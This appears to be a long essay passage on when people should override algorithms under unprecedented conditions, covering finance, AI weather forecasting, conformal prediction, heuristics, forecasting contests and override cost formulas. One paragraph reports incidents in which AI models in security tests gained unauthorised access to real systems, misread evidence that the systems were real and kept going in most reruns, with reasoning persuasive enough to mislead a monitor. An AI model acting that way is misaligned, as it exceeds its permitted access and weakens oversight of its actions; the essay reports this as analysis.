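Financial crises also differ in their details. Danielsson and Uthemann trace all crises to the same few weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system too opaque for anyone to know who is in trouble. But a regulator has to act on the specifics, which are new each time. In 2008 the crucial problem was that risky American mortgages were packaged into complex securities, and banks kept the parts whose risks they had modelled worst. The data existed beforehand, but nobody knew which data mattered until afterwards. Authorities also act to prevent the crises they foresee, so the ones that still happen are mostly those they did not foresee.

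The third difficulty is that people change their behavior in response to what the authorities do. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In the 1960s, for example, economists saw that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When governments tried to use this pattern by tolerating more inflation, firms and workers changed how they set prices and wages, and unemployment did not fall. Nobody can learn from past records how the next decade's bankers and politicians will respond to stress, since they do not know themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the most severe crises are uncertain in Knight's sense.

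Algorithms can change the market they learned from too. In a later paper, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who must decide whether to stay in a market or run. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches θ, which measures the system's resilience. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. A human who tries to run succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI investor is fast enough to succeed every time. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

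θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose *c* is half of *b*, and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is then 0.30 in a market of only human investors and 0.40 if half the investors are AI. A warning model trained on the human market would classify a resilience of 0.35 as safe, but the mixed market would collapse at that level. The formula is stylised and does not estimate the threshold for any real market.

Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that institutions come to trust AI because it does well at routine tasks, and then give it more important ones, so it is least reliable when the decision matters most. They call this wrong-way risk. The argument is plausible, but most of it would also apply to a human supervisor. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite evidence that AI can detect signs of financial stress better than people can, though they doubt that this extends to crises without precedent.

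### Weather without precedent

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove extreme cases from a model's training data and then test how well it forecasts such cases. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while the others lacked all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

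All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this failure. Sun and colleagues found more promising results from the versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one region, which seemed able to apply what they had learned from storms elsewhere.

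*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of three leading AI models. It covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record since 1979 for that calendar month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting each grid point separately. Most of the AI models beat the European weather centre's high-resolution physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model beat all of them on records at nearly every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so comparing their forecasts would not have exposed the problem reliably.

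Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40 degrees and a 70 percent chance of 34, such a model will forecast 35.8 degrees. The model may have captured the chance of a record correctly and still never forecast one. A single run of the physics model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach the extreme.

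Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possibilities. They tested two newer AI systems and the European centre's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of record temperatures lay above every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the better AI system and 11 to 21 percent for the other. Two researchers from the earlier study had told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic AI models would have similar limits. That suspicion seems to have been wrong, at least for heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also concludes that AI models mostly have more potential than physics models to predict extreme weather.

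Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI ensembles on 178 storms. The best one predicted the storm's location better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that allowed a comparison, but it still underestimated the strongest winds. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that physics models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. However, its formal review excludes preprints, where the newest tests of ensembles have appeared.

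An algorithm does not always fail when a case is unprecedented. A temperature that is new for one town in March may be ordinary in another town or in July. One AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. The same physical laws also apply in record storms and mild ones, whereas investors in a panic may abandon the habits a model learned from.

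### Whether the system can signal its own failure

An operator would not need to guess when to step in if the system could flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. The simplest method is a reject option, under which the system hands a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a mistake costs $100 and asking a person costs $10. The system should then hand over any case in which its chance of error is above 10 percent.

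This works well for familiar hard cases, such as a loan applicant who closely resembles both past defaulters and past repayers. It works badly under distribution shift, because the confidence comes from the same past data as the prediction. At 97 percent confidence, the system calculates an expected loss of $3 from deciding for itself, so it keeps the case. If it is right only 60 percent of the time in the new conditions, the true expected loss is $40. The sepsis alarm above reported 40 percent both before and after the virus arrived, so no threshold could have separated the two periods.

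Other methods check whether the new inputs look unfamiliar, regardless of the system's confidence. One test trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than chance, the inputs have changed. Others measure the distance between the two sets of data directly. None of these methods can detect a change in what the same inputs mean. A patient with a temperature of 39 degrees looks the same whether the cause is a bacterium or a virus, so a detector might pick up that fevers had become more common but not that they now had a different cause. Monitoring can also track the wrong things. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics warns that supervisors' dashboards may miss new risks because they are built on past performance and practices.

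Conformal prediction, a more ambitious method, gives a set of possible answers with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right one in, say, at least 90 percent of cases. Engineers hold back some past cases and score how badly the model's prediction fitted the true answer in each. With 99 held-back cases, they take the 90th lowest score as the cutoff. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90.

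The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the sets are then larger. But it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability, and a distribution shift breaks this assumption.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much this matters using business records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models on records up to February 2020 for eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping point, with 50 versions for each task. Lee then set the cutoffs using data from February to July 2020, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90 percent of the time, and tested the models on later orders.

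| Task | Weight of the most important input | Fall in coverage (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment terms (sales) | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition (sales) | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point (item) | 48.8% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms (item) | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant (item) | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms (sales) | 23.7% | 8.5 |

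Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal barely predicted the damage (the correlation was at most 0.19). Performance collapsed on three tasks and was almost unaffected on the sales office task. An operator who took over whenever the detector fired would have taken over all eight, including that one. The cutoffs also came from the first months of the pandemic, so data from early in the upheaval did not protect the models later on.

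The models' confidence would have been no better a guide. In the tasks where the models failed worst, their predictions became more confident as they became wrong, so a reject option would have handed fewer cases to people when it should have handed over more.

Lee found that a model's reliance on a single input was a better warning sign, and engineers can measure it before they put the model to use. Across the eight tasks, this reliance had a correlation of 0.83 with the fall in coverage. The models that failed worst relied on inputs such as transaction numbers, whose values in the new data had hardly ever appeared in the old data. However, eight tasks is a small sample, and the measure would have raised a false alarm about the sales office model. It also worked much less well for neural networks and for another common type of model. Still, the result suggests that an organisation can learn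 more about a model's fragility by examining what it depends on than by waiting for a detector to raise an alarm.

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, can also fail to recognise the conditions they are in, even though they can investigate their surroundings and reason about them. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. One model stopped when it recognised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns.

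In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of the model without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A monitoring program that read the original model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning was persuasive. These were unusual tests in which the models had instructions to attack, and Anthropic's newer models behave this way less often, though still at rates it finds concerning. The incidents are a reason to have something other than the agent judge whether conditions have changed, and to keep the agent's explanation from influencing that judgment.

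### Retraining and its limits

Engineers can sometimes repair a model once they know it has failed. The intensive care model that performed poorly with new software worked again after researchers changed how it received its data. Epic has also updated its sepsis model, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. When comparing a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gives the patient with sepsis a higher score between 82 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the hospital. It still produced many alerts, most of them false, and the study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

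Some systems adapt without waiting for engineers. Adaptive conformal prediction changes its target after every case. If α is the error rate the system currently aims for, and the desired rate is 10 percent, a typical rule is

new α = α + 0.01 × (0.10 − error),

where the error is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. Each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. After twelve misses in a row, α falls below zero and the set includes every possible answer. Lee found that a method of this kind restored coverage after a severe shift, but the sets became much less informative. A system that lists every possible shipping point is never wrong, but someone else has to choose one.

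Retraining did not fully solve the problem in Lee's study either. In a single training run, it recovered about 19 percentage points of coverage, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both remedies need data from the new conditions, including outcomes. A hospital finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default. In a financial crisis, much of the damage occurs before there are enough outcomes to learn from, and the authorities' response may change how the next crisis unfolds. Until the outcomes arrive, an organisation has to choose between the old model, a cruder rule and human judgment. Michigan's committee switched off the alerts, which left doctors and nurses to look for sepsis without them.

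## Whether people judge better when probabilities are unknown

An organisation that switches off a failing algorithm leaves the decision to people, who may do no better. Suppose a bank's credit model normally judges 85 percent of applicants correctly, and its loan officers judge 75 percent correctly. A recession then lowers the model's accuracy to 65 percent. If the officers' accuracy is still 75 percent, they should take over. If it has fallen to 60 percent, the bank should keep using the model. The model's accuracy drops by the same amount in both cases, so that drop alone cannot justify an override.

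Researchers who expect people to do better under Knightian uncertainty usually argue either that people rely on simple rules that still work when conditions change, or that people understand causes, so they can think about events that appear in no data.

### Simple rules in unstable worlds

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. The player can catch it by running so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant, without calculating the ball's path from its speed, its spin and the wind.

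Gigerenzer's stable-world principle is that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data. When conditions change unpredictably, a rule that uses one or two cues may predict better. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract from his 2022 book, also claims that human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, tie the argument to the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They consider probability theory and statistics the best tools for risk, but think uncertainty calls for simple rules that are robust rather than optimal.

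Part of the reasoning is mathematical. If engineers could fit the same model to many different samples of past cases, its average squared error on new cases would be

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between a model's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample, and no model can remove the noise. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is usually low. But it also fits random variation in its sample, so its variance is high.

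Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves on an average Monday. The manager always predicts 110, which gives a bias of 10, no variance and a squared error of 100, ignoring noise in sales. A complex model fitted to a few weeks of sales is right on average, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 15, so its squared error is 225. With nine times as much data, the model's squared error would fall to 25, well below the manager's.

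This explains why simple rules can do better when data are scarce, but not why they should keep doing so after conditions change, because the calculation assumes that old and new cases come from the same source. If a supermarket opens next door and the bakery's average falls to 60 loaves, the manager's fixed guess of 110 will be even further off than the model's 100. A simple rule can adjust to such a change only if it uses fresh information, such as last Monday's sales.

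### The influenza test

Gigerenzer's group tested a rule of this kind against Google Flu Trends, an algorithm that estimated what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers had chosen its 45 variables from 50 million search queries. After it missed the swine flu pandemic in 2009, they raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated the share in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) says that press reports in February 2013 revealed it was predicting more than double the official figure. Google closed Flu Trends in 2015 after two more updates.

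*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule it calls the recency heuristic. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits that are for flu this week will equal the latest official figure, which is for the week before. The comparison covered every week from March 2007 to August 2015 for which Google had made a prediction. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

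| Method | Error against final official figures | Error using figures as first released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | about the same as the heuristic | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Predicting zero every week | 1.8 | 1.94 |

The heuristic's error was about half of Google's, and in each of the country's ten regions it was smaller in most weeks. But officials revise their figures later, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first release. With those figures, the heuristic's lead over Google was smaller, and a regression with two parameters did slightly better than both. Google's algorithm also updated its estimate every day, an advantage these averages don't measure. The heuristic could forecast a week only when it was nearly over, because the official figure for the previous week came out that Friday.

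Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the recency heuristic did better because it adapts, not because it is simple. If the share of flu visits jumps from 2 percent to 5 percent and stays there, a model built around the old average will be wrong by 3 points every week until someone updates it, while the heuristic will be wrong by 3 points only once. But if cases double every week, the heuristic will always predict half the true number, which is a serious flaw in a rule for epidemics. In their reply, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) developed a second heuristic that accounts for the recent trend.

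Castle seems right about this. She notes that a highly complex model won the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest, and that engineers can build the same adaptability into models that use big data. Lazer and colleagues also found that combining Google's estimates with recent official figures worked better than either alone.

More important for the question of override, the winning rule in the influenza test was itself an algorithm. No person made a forecast. The rule's designers based it on the psychological finding that people recall recent events more easily than distant ones, but a computer applied it the same way every week. Meehl's studies suggest that a person would have applied it less consistently and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

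A test with customer records supports the same point. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers that they considered a customer lost after nine months without a purchase. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23 percent of the airline's customers, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27 percent. For the clothing company, the error rates were 17 percent for the rule and 25 percent for the model. The two methods tied for an online music shop. Although the rule came from managers, the researchers applied it mechanically.

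Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite evidence against the idea that people do better in unstable conditions. A 1998 review by William Sherden concluded that economists beat simple heuristics at forecasting very stable quantities, such as government spending, but lost to them on very volatile ones, such as interest rates. Economists often use models too, so this was not a test of human judgment alone.

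An organisation that fears its main algorithm will fail could therefore prepare a simpler one to replace it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer* describes work with the Bank of England on rules for identifying banks that are likely to fail from the answers to a few questions. These rules predicted failures in the 2007–2008 crisis about as well as standard regressions that needed more information. A supervisor can also understand such a rule completely, which makes it easier to see when it no longer applies.

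### Reasoning from causes

A heuristic that extrapolates from last week's figure cannot be used when there is no such figure. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people can still reason about such cases because they have theories about what causes what. In their view, AI predicts from past data and so mostly imitates the past. A person can believe something that existing data do not support, and then run experiments to produce the data that would test it. They call this mismatch between belief and data a data-belief asymmetry.

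Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 most attempts had failed, some fatally, and prominent scientists doubted that powered flight was practical. The Wright brothers had a theory of what earlier designs lacked, and they built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of different wings. An algorithm trained on the evidence available before then would presumably have recommended against trying to build an airplane.

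Felin and Holweg also point out that people need little data to learn a language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in its first five years. The latest large language models in early 2024 had trained on about 13 trillion words and word fragments, roughly 356,000 times as many. If people can also judge dangers from little data, they should have an advantage when there are few examples. But Felin and Holweg acknowledge that children also learn through sight, touch and other senses, and that evolution has prepared their brains for the task. Mortgage securities are too recent for evolution to have prepared people to judge their dangers.

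*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects essays from a debate in which Felin restates the case. He imagines a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was on trial for arguing that the Earth goes around the Sun. Felin thinks the model would have called the theory delusional. He also cites real models whose training texts end at dates between 1913 and 1946, and says they repeat the dominant beliefs of their time.

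His best evidence comes from Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists. Those who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in startups similar to past successes, and got better at predicting ordinary outcomes. But they became less likely to back the unusual startups that turned into rare, very large successes. Because these investors were people using a tool, the study doesn't show how a newer system working alone would have chosen.

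Felipe Csaszar, a strategy researcher, responds in the same debate that people, too, learn only from past experience. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of aviation research and failure. He thinks critics should compare AI with real experts rather than perfect reasoners. In one study he cites, experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of cavities and reported cavities in about 31 percent of cases that had none.

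Felin's claim that an AI trained on past data cannot come up with anything genuinely new looks wrong. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) notes that AI systems have already designed proteins and discovered physical laws. The weaker claim, that causal knowledge is especially valuable where data are lacking, is more plausible. For example, the doctors at Michigan could work out why the sepsis alarm was producing so many alerts, but the alarm had no data from which to learn this.

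However, it is easier to know why an algorithm is wrong than to know the right answer. The same doctors still had to work out how to treat a disease they had never seen. The Wright brothers could test their theory over several years, while an operator may have minutes and no chance to experiment. Many other inventors also believed, against the evidence, that their machines would fly, and most of them were wrong. So neither an operator's willingness to depart from the data nor his confidence in a theory shows that he is right.

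### Whether the future can be computed

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, make a more general argument about the limits of AI. They divide the Knightian uncertainty that entrepreneurs face into four related problems:

- Actor ignorance means that the person lacks relevant knowledge.
- Practical indeterminism means that present facts do not settle how things will turn out.
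- Agentic novelty means that people may do or invent something new.
- Competitive recursion means that rivals respond to one another's moves and expectations, so a prediction can change what it predicts.

A company deciding whether to launch a new kind of battery faces all four problems. It may not know what a competitor has in its laboratory, and its own launch may cause the competitor to cut prices. Townsend and colleagues argue that some of these problems are computationally irreducible, which means the only way to get the answer is to let events unfold. More data would reduce the company's ignorance but would not reveal an invention that no one has made yet.

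The reason this should favour people is less clear. If present facts do not determine what a competitor will do, the company's founder cannot deduce it from them either. Only actor ignorance clearly allows a human advantage, because the founder may have private information, such as from a conversation with a supplier. Agentic novelty may also help the founder a little, since a person who can change the future has less need to predict it. But this applies much more to an entrepreneur choosing what to build than to an operator deciding whether to trust a warning.

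In *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) disagree with Townsend and colleagues' treatment of the subject. There is a good case for rethinking the concept, because a stronger AI could reduce uncertainty that comes from the limits of present knowledge, as astronomy did with eclipses, but not uncertainty about events that nothing has yet determined.

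Ramoglou suggests in a later article, *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, that the scarce human skill may turn out to be restraint. AI can now produce ideas for new businesses at almost no cost, and someone has to reject the attractive ones that do not withstand scrutiny. This role is nearly the opposite of the one Felin has in mind for people, which is to imagine what the machine cannot.

### A tournament on new ventures

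If people are better than AI systems at saying no, the advantage should appear when both judge the same proposals. Csaszar and colleagues had people and AI models judge 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps to fund new products. They chose projects that had launched after the models' training data ended. They collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so neither the models nor the people could have known the results.

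The models and the people received the same anonymous project summaries of about 500 words each. Each language model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more money. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, doing three each. Three investors with business school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

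Csaszar and colleagues then correlated each ranking with the amounts the projects raised. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would score 0 on average.

| Forecaster | Correlation with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

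Several other models also scored above 0.60. Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67, which is lower than the model's score alone.

The gap between the best model and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The gap between the best model and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The best of about 20 models will also look somewhat better than it is, because luck partly decides which one comes first. In a second sample of 26 projects, tested without human participants, the models scored slightly lower, although Gemini and the GPT-5 models were still among the strongest.

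The managers did much better on another measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so an investor would care mostly about finding the few big successes. The managers' top five projects raised 85 percent as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised 50 percent as much. Several models scored about as high as the managers. The managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects, but they recognised most of the winners. An average score can therefore mislead about who judges best when a few extreme outcomes matter more than all the rest, as they do in a crisis.

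The tournament tested only how well people and models evaluated ventures from summaries whose contents someone else had chosen. They did not have to think of a venture, look for missing information or act on their choice. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the view that people have an advantage under deep Knightian uncertainty. Each project was new, but the public had already decided whether to fund many thousands like it, so the models had plenty of relevant examples to draw on. Although the result is strong evidence about new examples of a familiar kind, it is therefore weak evidence about how people and models compare when the kind of event is itself new.

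### AI and expert forecasters

Experts have a poor record of forecasting political and economic events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for such forecasts over many years, and his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock later found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, predict such events consistently well, so comparing AI with them is a harder test than comparing it with typical experts.

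Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others in which a combination of language models rivalled a crowd of human forecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a harder test because models and people forecast events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 the superforecasters were ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. The institute estimated that if the models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since those scores came out, so system designers should not assume that the best human forecasters still have that lead.

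Few operators are superforecasters. A hospital or bank deciding whether its staff should override an algorithm needs to compare the algorithm with those staff, who may be more like the managers in the Kickstarter tournament.

Forecasting contests can provide little evidence about Knightian uncertainty because their questions have known possible answers and settle by a fixed date, and many of them resemble earlier questions. A contest also needs many cases to separate skill from luck, and with that many similar cases the uncertainty would no longer be Knightian. Evidence about unprecedented events therefore has to come from the few that have occurred.

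### Investment funds in two crises

Finance offers something close to a natural experiment, because some funds trade by algorithm, others rely on human judgment, and a market shock hits both at once. In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose investments by mathematical rules, suddenly lost a lot of money although the stock market as a whole moved fairly little. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, simulated a simple quantitative strategy of buying shares that had done badly and selling shares that had done well. It lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday.

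A fund that followed this strategy with $100 would have had $93.30 on Thursday evening. Its managers would have had $98.82 a day later if they had left the algorithm running, but would have locked in the $6.70 loss if they had overridden it and sold everything. Real funds had borrowed heavily, which multiplied their losses and gains, and some had to sell because they might not have been able to repay their lenders.

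Khandani and Lo suspected that the losses began when at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned and led them to sell too. If so, managers who cut their positions to protect their own funds made the losses worse for everyone else. But nobody could have been sure on Thursday that prices would recover on Friday. If the selling had gone on for another week, the managers who sold would have saved their funds, and commentators would now cite them as proof of the value of human judgment.

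In the stock market crash of March 2020, by contrast, some human-run funds did better than quantitative ones. The investor Bill Ackman concluded in February that the coronavirus would badly damage the economy. His fund paid about $27 million for insurance against companies defaulting on their debts, and made about $2.6 billion from it within a few weeks. The funds that the quantitative firm Renaissance Technologies ran for outside investors lost heavily that year. Renaissance told clients that models trained on historical data could be expected to perform abnormally in such an abnormal year. Ackman had no record of similar pandemics in modern markets, but he could reason about what would happen if governments closed shops, which is the kind of causal thinking Felin and Holweg describe.

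Yet Renaissance's Medallion fund, which also trades by algorithm but is open almost only to employees, had one of its best years. Results differed so much within one firm that the choice between people and algorithms can hardly explain by itself how funds fared in the crash.

Any comparison between the two kinds of fund also has serious selection problems. Nobody randomly assigned funds to human or automated management, and the two groups hold different investments and borrow different amounts. Most databases rely on funds to report their own results, and a fund about to collapse may stop reporting. Quantitative funds also employ people who can reduce an algorithm's positions, so their results include some overrides. The press remembers Ackman because he was right, while investors who predicted disaster in other years and lost money betting on it are harder to find. Finally, hundreds of funds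 that went through the same crash do not provide hundreds of independent tests, and a manager whose temperament suited March 2020 might have done badly in August 2007.

### The Petrov incident

People who defend human override often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported first one US nuclear missile launch and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

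Petrov had no statistics on nuclear wars, so he reasoned about causes. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would fire hundreds of missiles rather than five. He knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Even so, he later said he had never been certain, and he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

Petrov's decision shows how a person can use knowledge that a warning system lacks, but it doesn't show how often such decisions succeed. If officers in his position were right only one time in 20, there would still be a 5 percent chance that the first one was right. By the usual statistical standard, a single success is compatible with any success rate from 5 to 100 percent. Even that range assumes that someone chose the case before knowing its outcome, but Petrov is famous because he was right. If a similar case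 had ended in a mistaken nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

The incident also tested only how an officer would respond to a false warning. An officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well that night, but would have failed to report a real attack. A single false alarm therefore doesn't show whether an officer has good judgment or is generally reluctant to believe bad news. Petrov himself did not think people in general would have done the same. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that if one of the others had been on shift, they would have raised the alarm.

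## When an override is worth making

Judging an operator such as Petrov requires knowing how often the operator overrides the algorithm when it has failed (the hit rate) and when it has not (the false-alarm rate). An organisation deciding whether to allow overrides also needs to know how often the algorithm fails and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The basic condition

Let *q* be the chance that the algorithm has failed in a given case, *h* the operator's hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A right override averts a loss of *G*, and a wrong one causes a loss of *L*. Right overrides then save an average of qhG per case, while wrong ones cost (1 − q)fL. Allowing overrides pays when

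qhG > (1 − q)fL.

Suppose an algorithm fails once in 1,000 cases. An operator catches 80 percent of the failures but wrongly overrides 2 percent of sound decisions, and each wrong override causes a loss of 1 unit. Over 1,000 cases, the operator makes an average of 0.8 right overrides and about 20 wrong ones. If a right override averts a loss of 10 units, the right ones save 8 units and the wrong ones lose 20, so the organisation loses about 12 units by allowing overrides. If a right override averts a loss of 100 units, the organisation gains about 60.

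In both versions the operator is wrong in about 25 of every 26 overrides. Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often people's exceptions prove right. That record alone would make this operator look incompetent even in the version where overrides gain 60 units, so it also has to include the losses from errors.

An operator does not need to be convinced that the algorithm has failed before overriding it. If a right override prevents 100 units of harm and a wrong one causes 1, overriding reduces expected harm whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 101. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, by the economist Charles Manski (2026), criticises medical research for ignoring the relative harm of different mistakes. Researchers usually recommend a new treatment only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it is no better than the old one. By convention, they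 set the chance of wrongly adopting a useless treatment at 5 percent and the chance of wrongly rejecting a useful one at 10 to 20 percent, regardless of how much patients would lose from each mistake.

The condition can also be written as

q/(1 − q) > (f/h) × (L/G).

With these rates, failures must occur in more than about 1 case in 400 for overrides to produce a net gain if *G* is 10, or 1 in 4,000 if *G* is 100. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because sound decisions far outnumber failures. If the operator in the example wrongly overrode 12 percent of sound decisions, the gain of 60 units would become a loss of about 40.

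An automatic system can also serve as the safeguard in place of a person. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar calculation for choosing between the two, based on the misses and false alarms of each. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 60 percent of failures and wrongly intervenes in 0.5 percent of sound cases. Over 1,000 cases, if *G* is 10, the monitor gains about 1 unit and the operator loses 12. If *G* is 100, the monitor gains about 55 and the operator gains 60. The operator is the better choice only for the more serious failures, and then only slightly.

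### When the failure rate is unknown

The algorithm works most of the time, so wrong overrides are common and an organisation can usually estimate *f* and *L* from everyday records. The organisation has far less evidence about *q*, the chance of failure.

One approach is to find the range of values the evidence allows. Researchers in Manski's field, partial identification, work out what they can conclude from data using only assumptions they can defend. Suppose a bank knows the outcomes of 99.71 percent of its algorithm's decisions, and 1 in 10,000 of those were failures. Then *q* is about 0.0001 if none of the 0.29 percent with missing outcomes failed, and about 0.003 if all of them did. More records with the same gaps would not narrow this range. The bank could get a single figure by assuming that the missing cases are like the others, but cases often go missing for reasons connected with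 how they turned out. Manski calls the habit of making such assumptions to get an exact answer "incredible certitude".

If overrides paid at every value in the range, the bank would not need to know which value was correct. With *G* at 10, however, the break-even point is about 0.0025, which lies inside the range. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, sets out the two best known. Let w(c, s) be the benefit from action *c* if the true state of the world is *s*. Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case:

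max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)].

Minimax regret looks at how far each action could fall short of the best action available, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest:

min over c of {max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]}.

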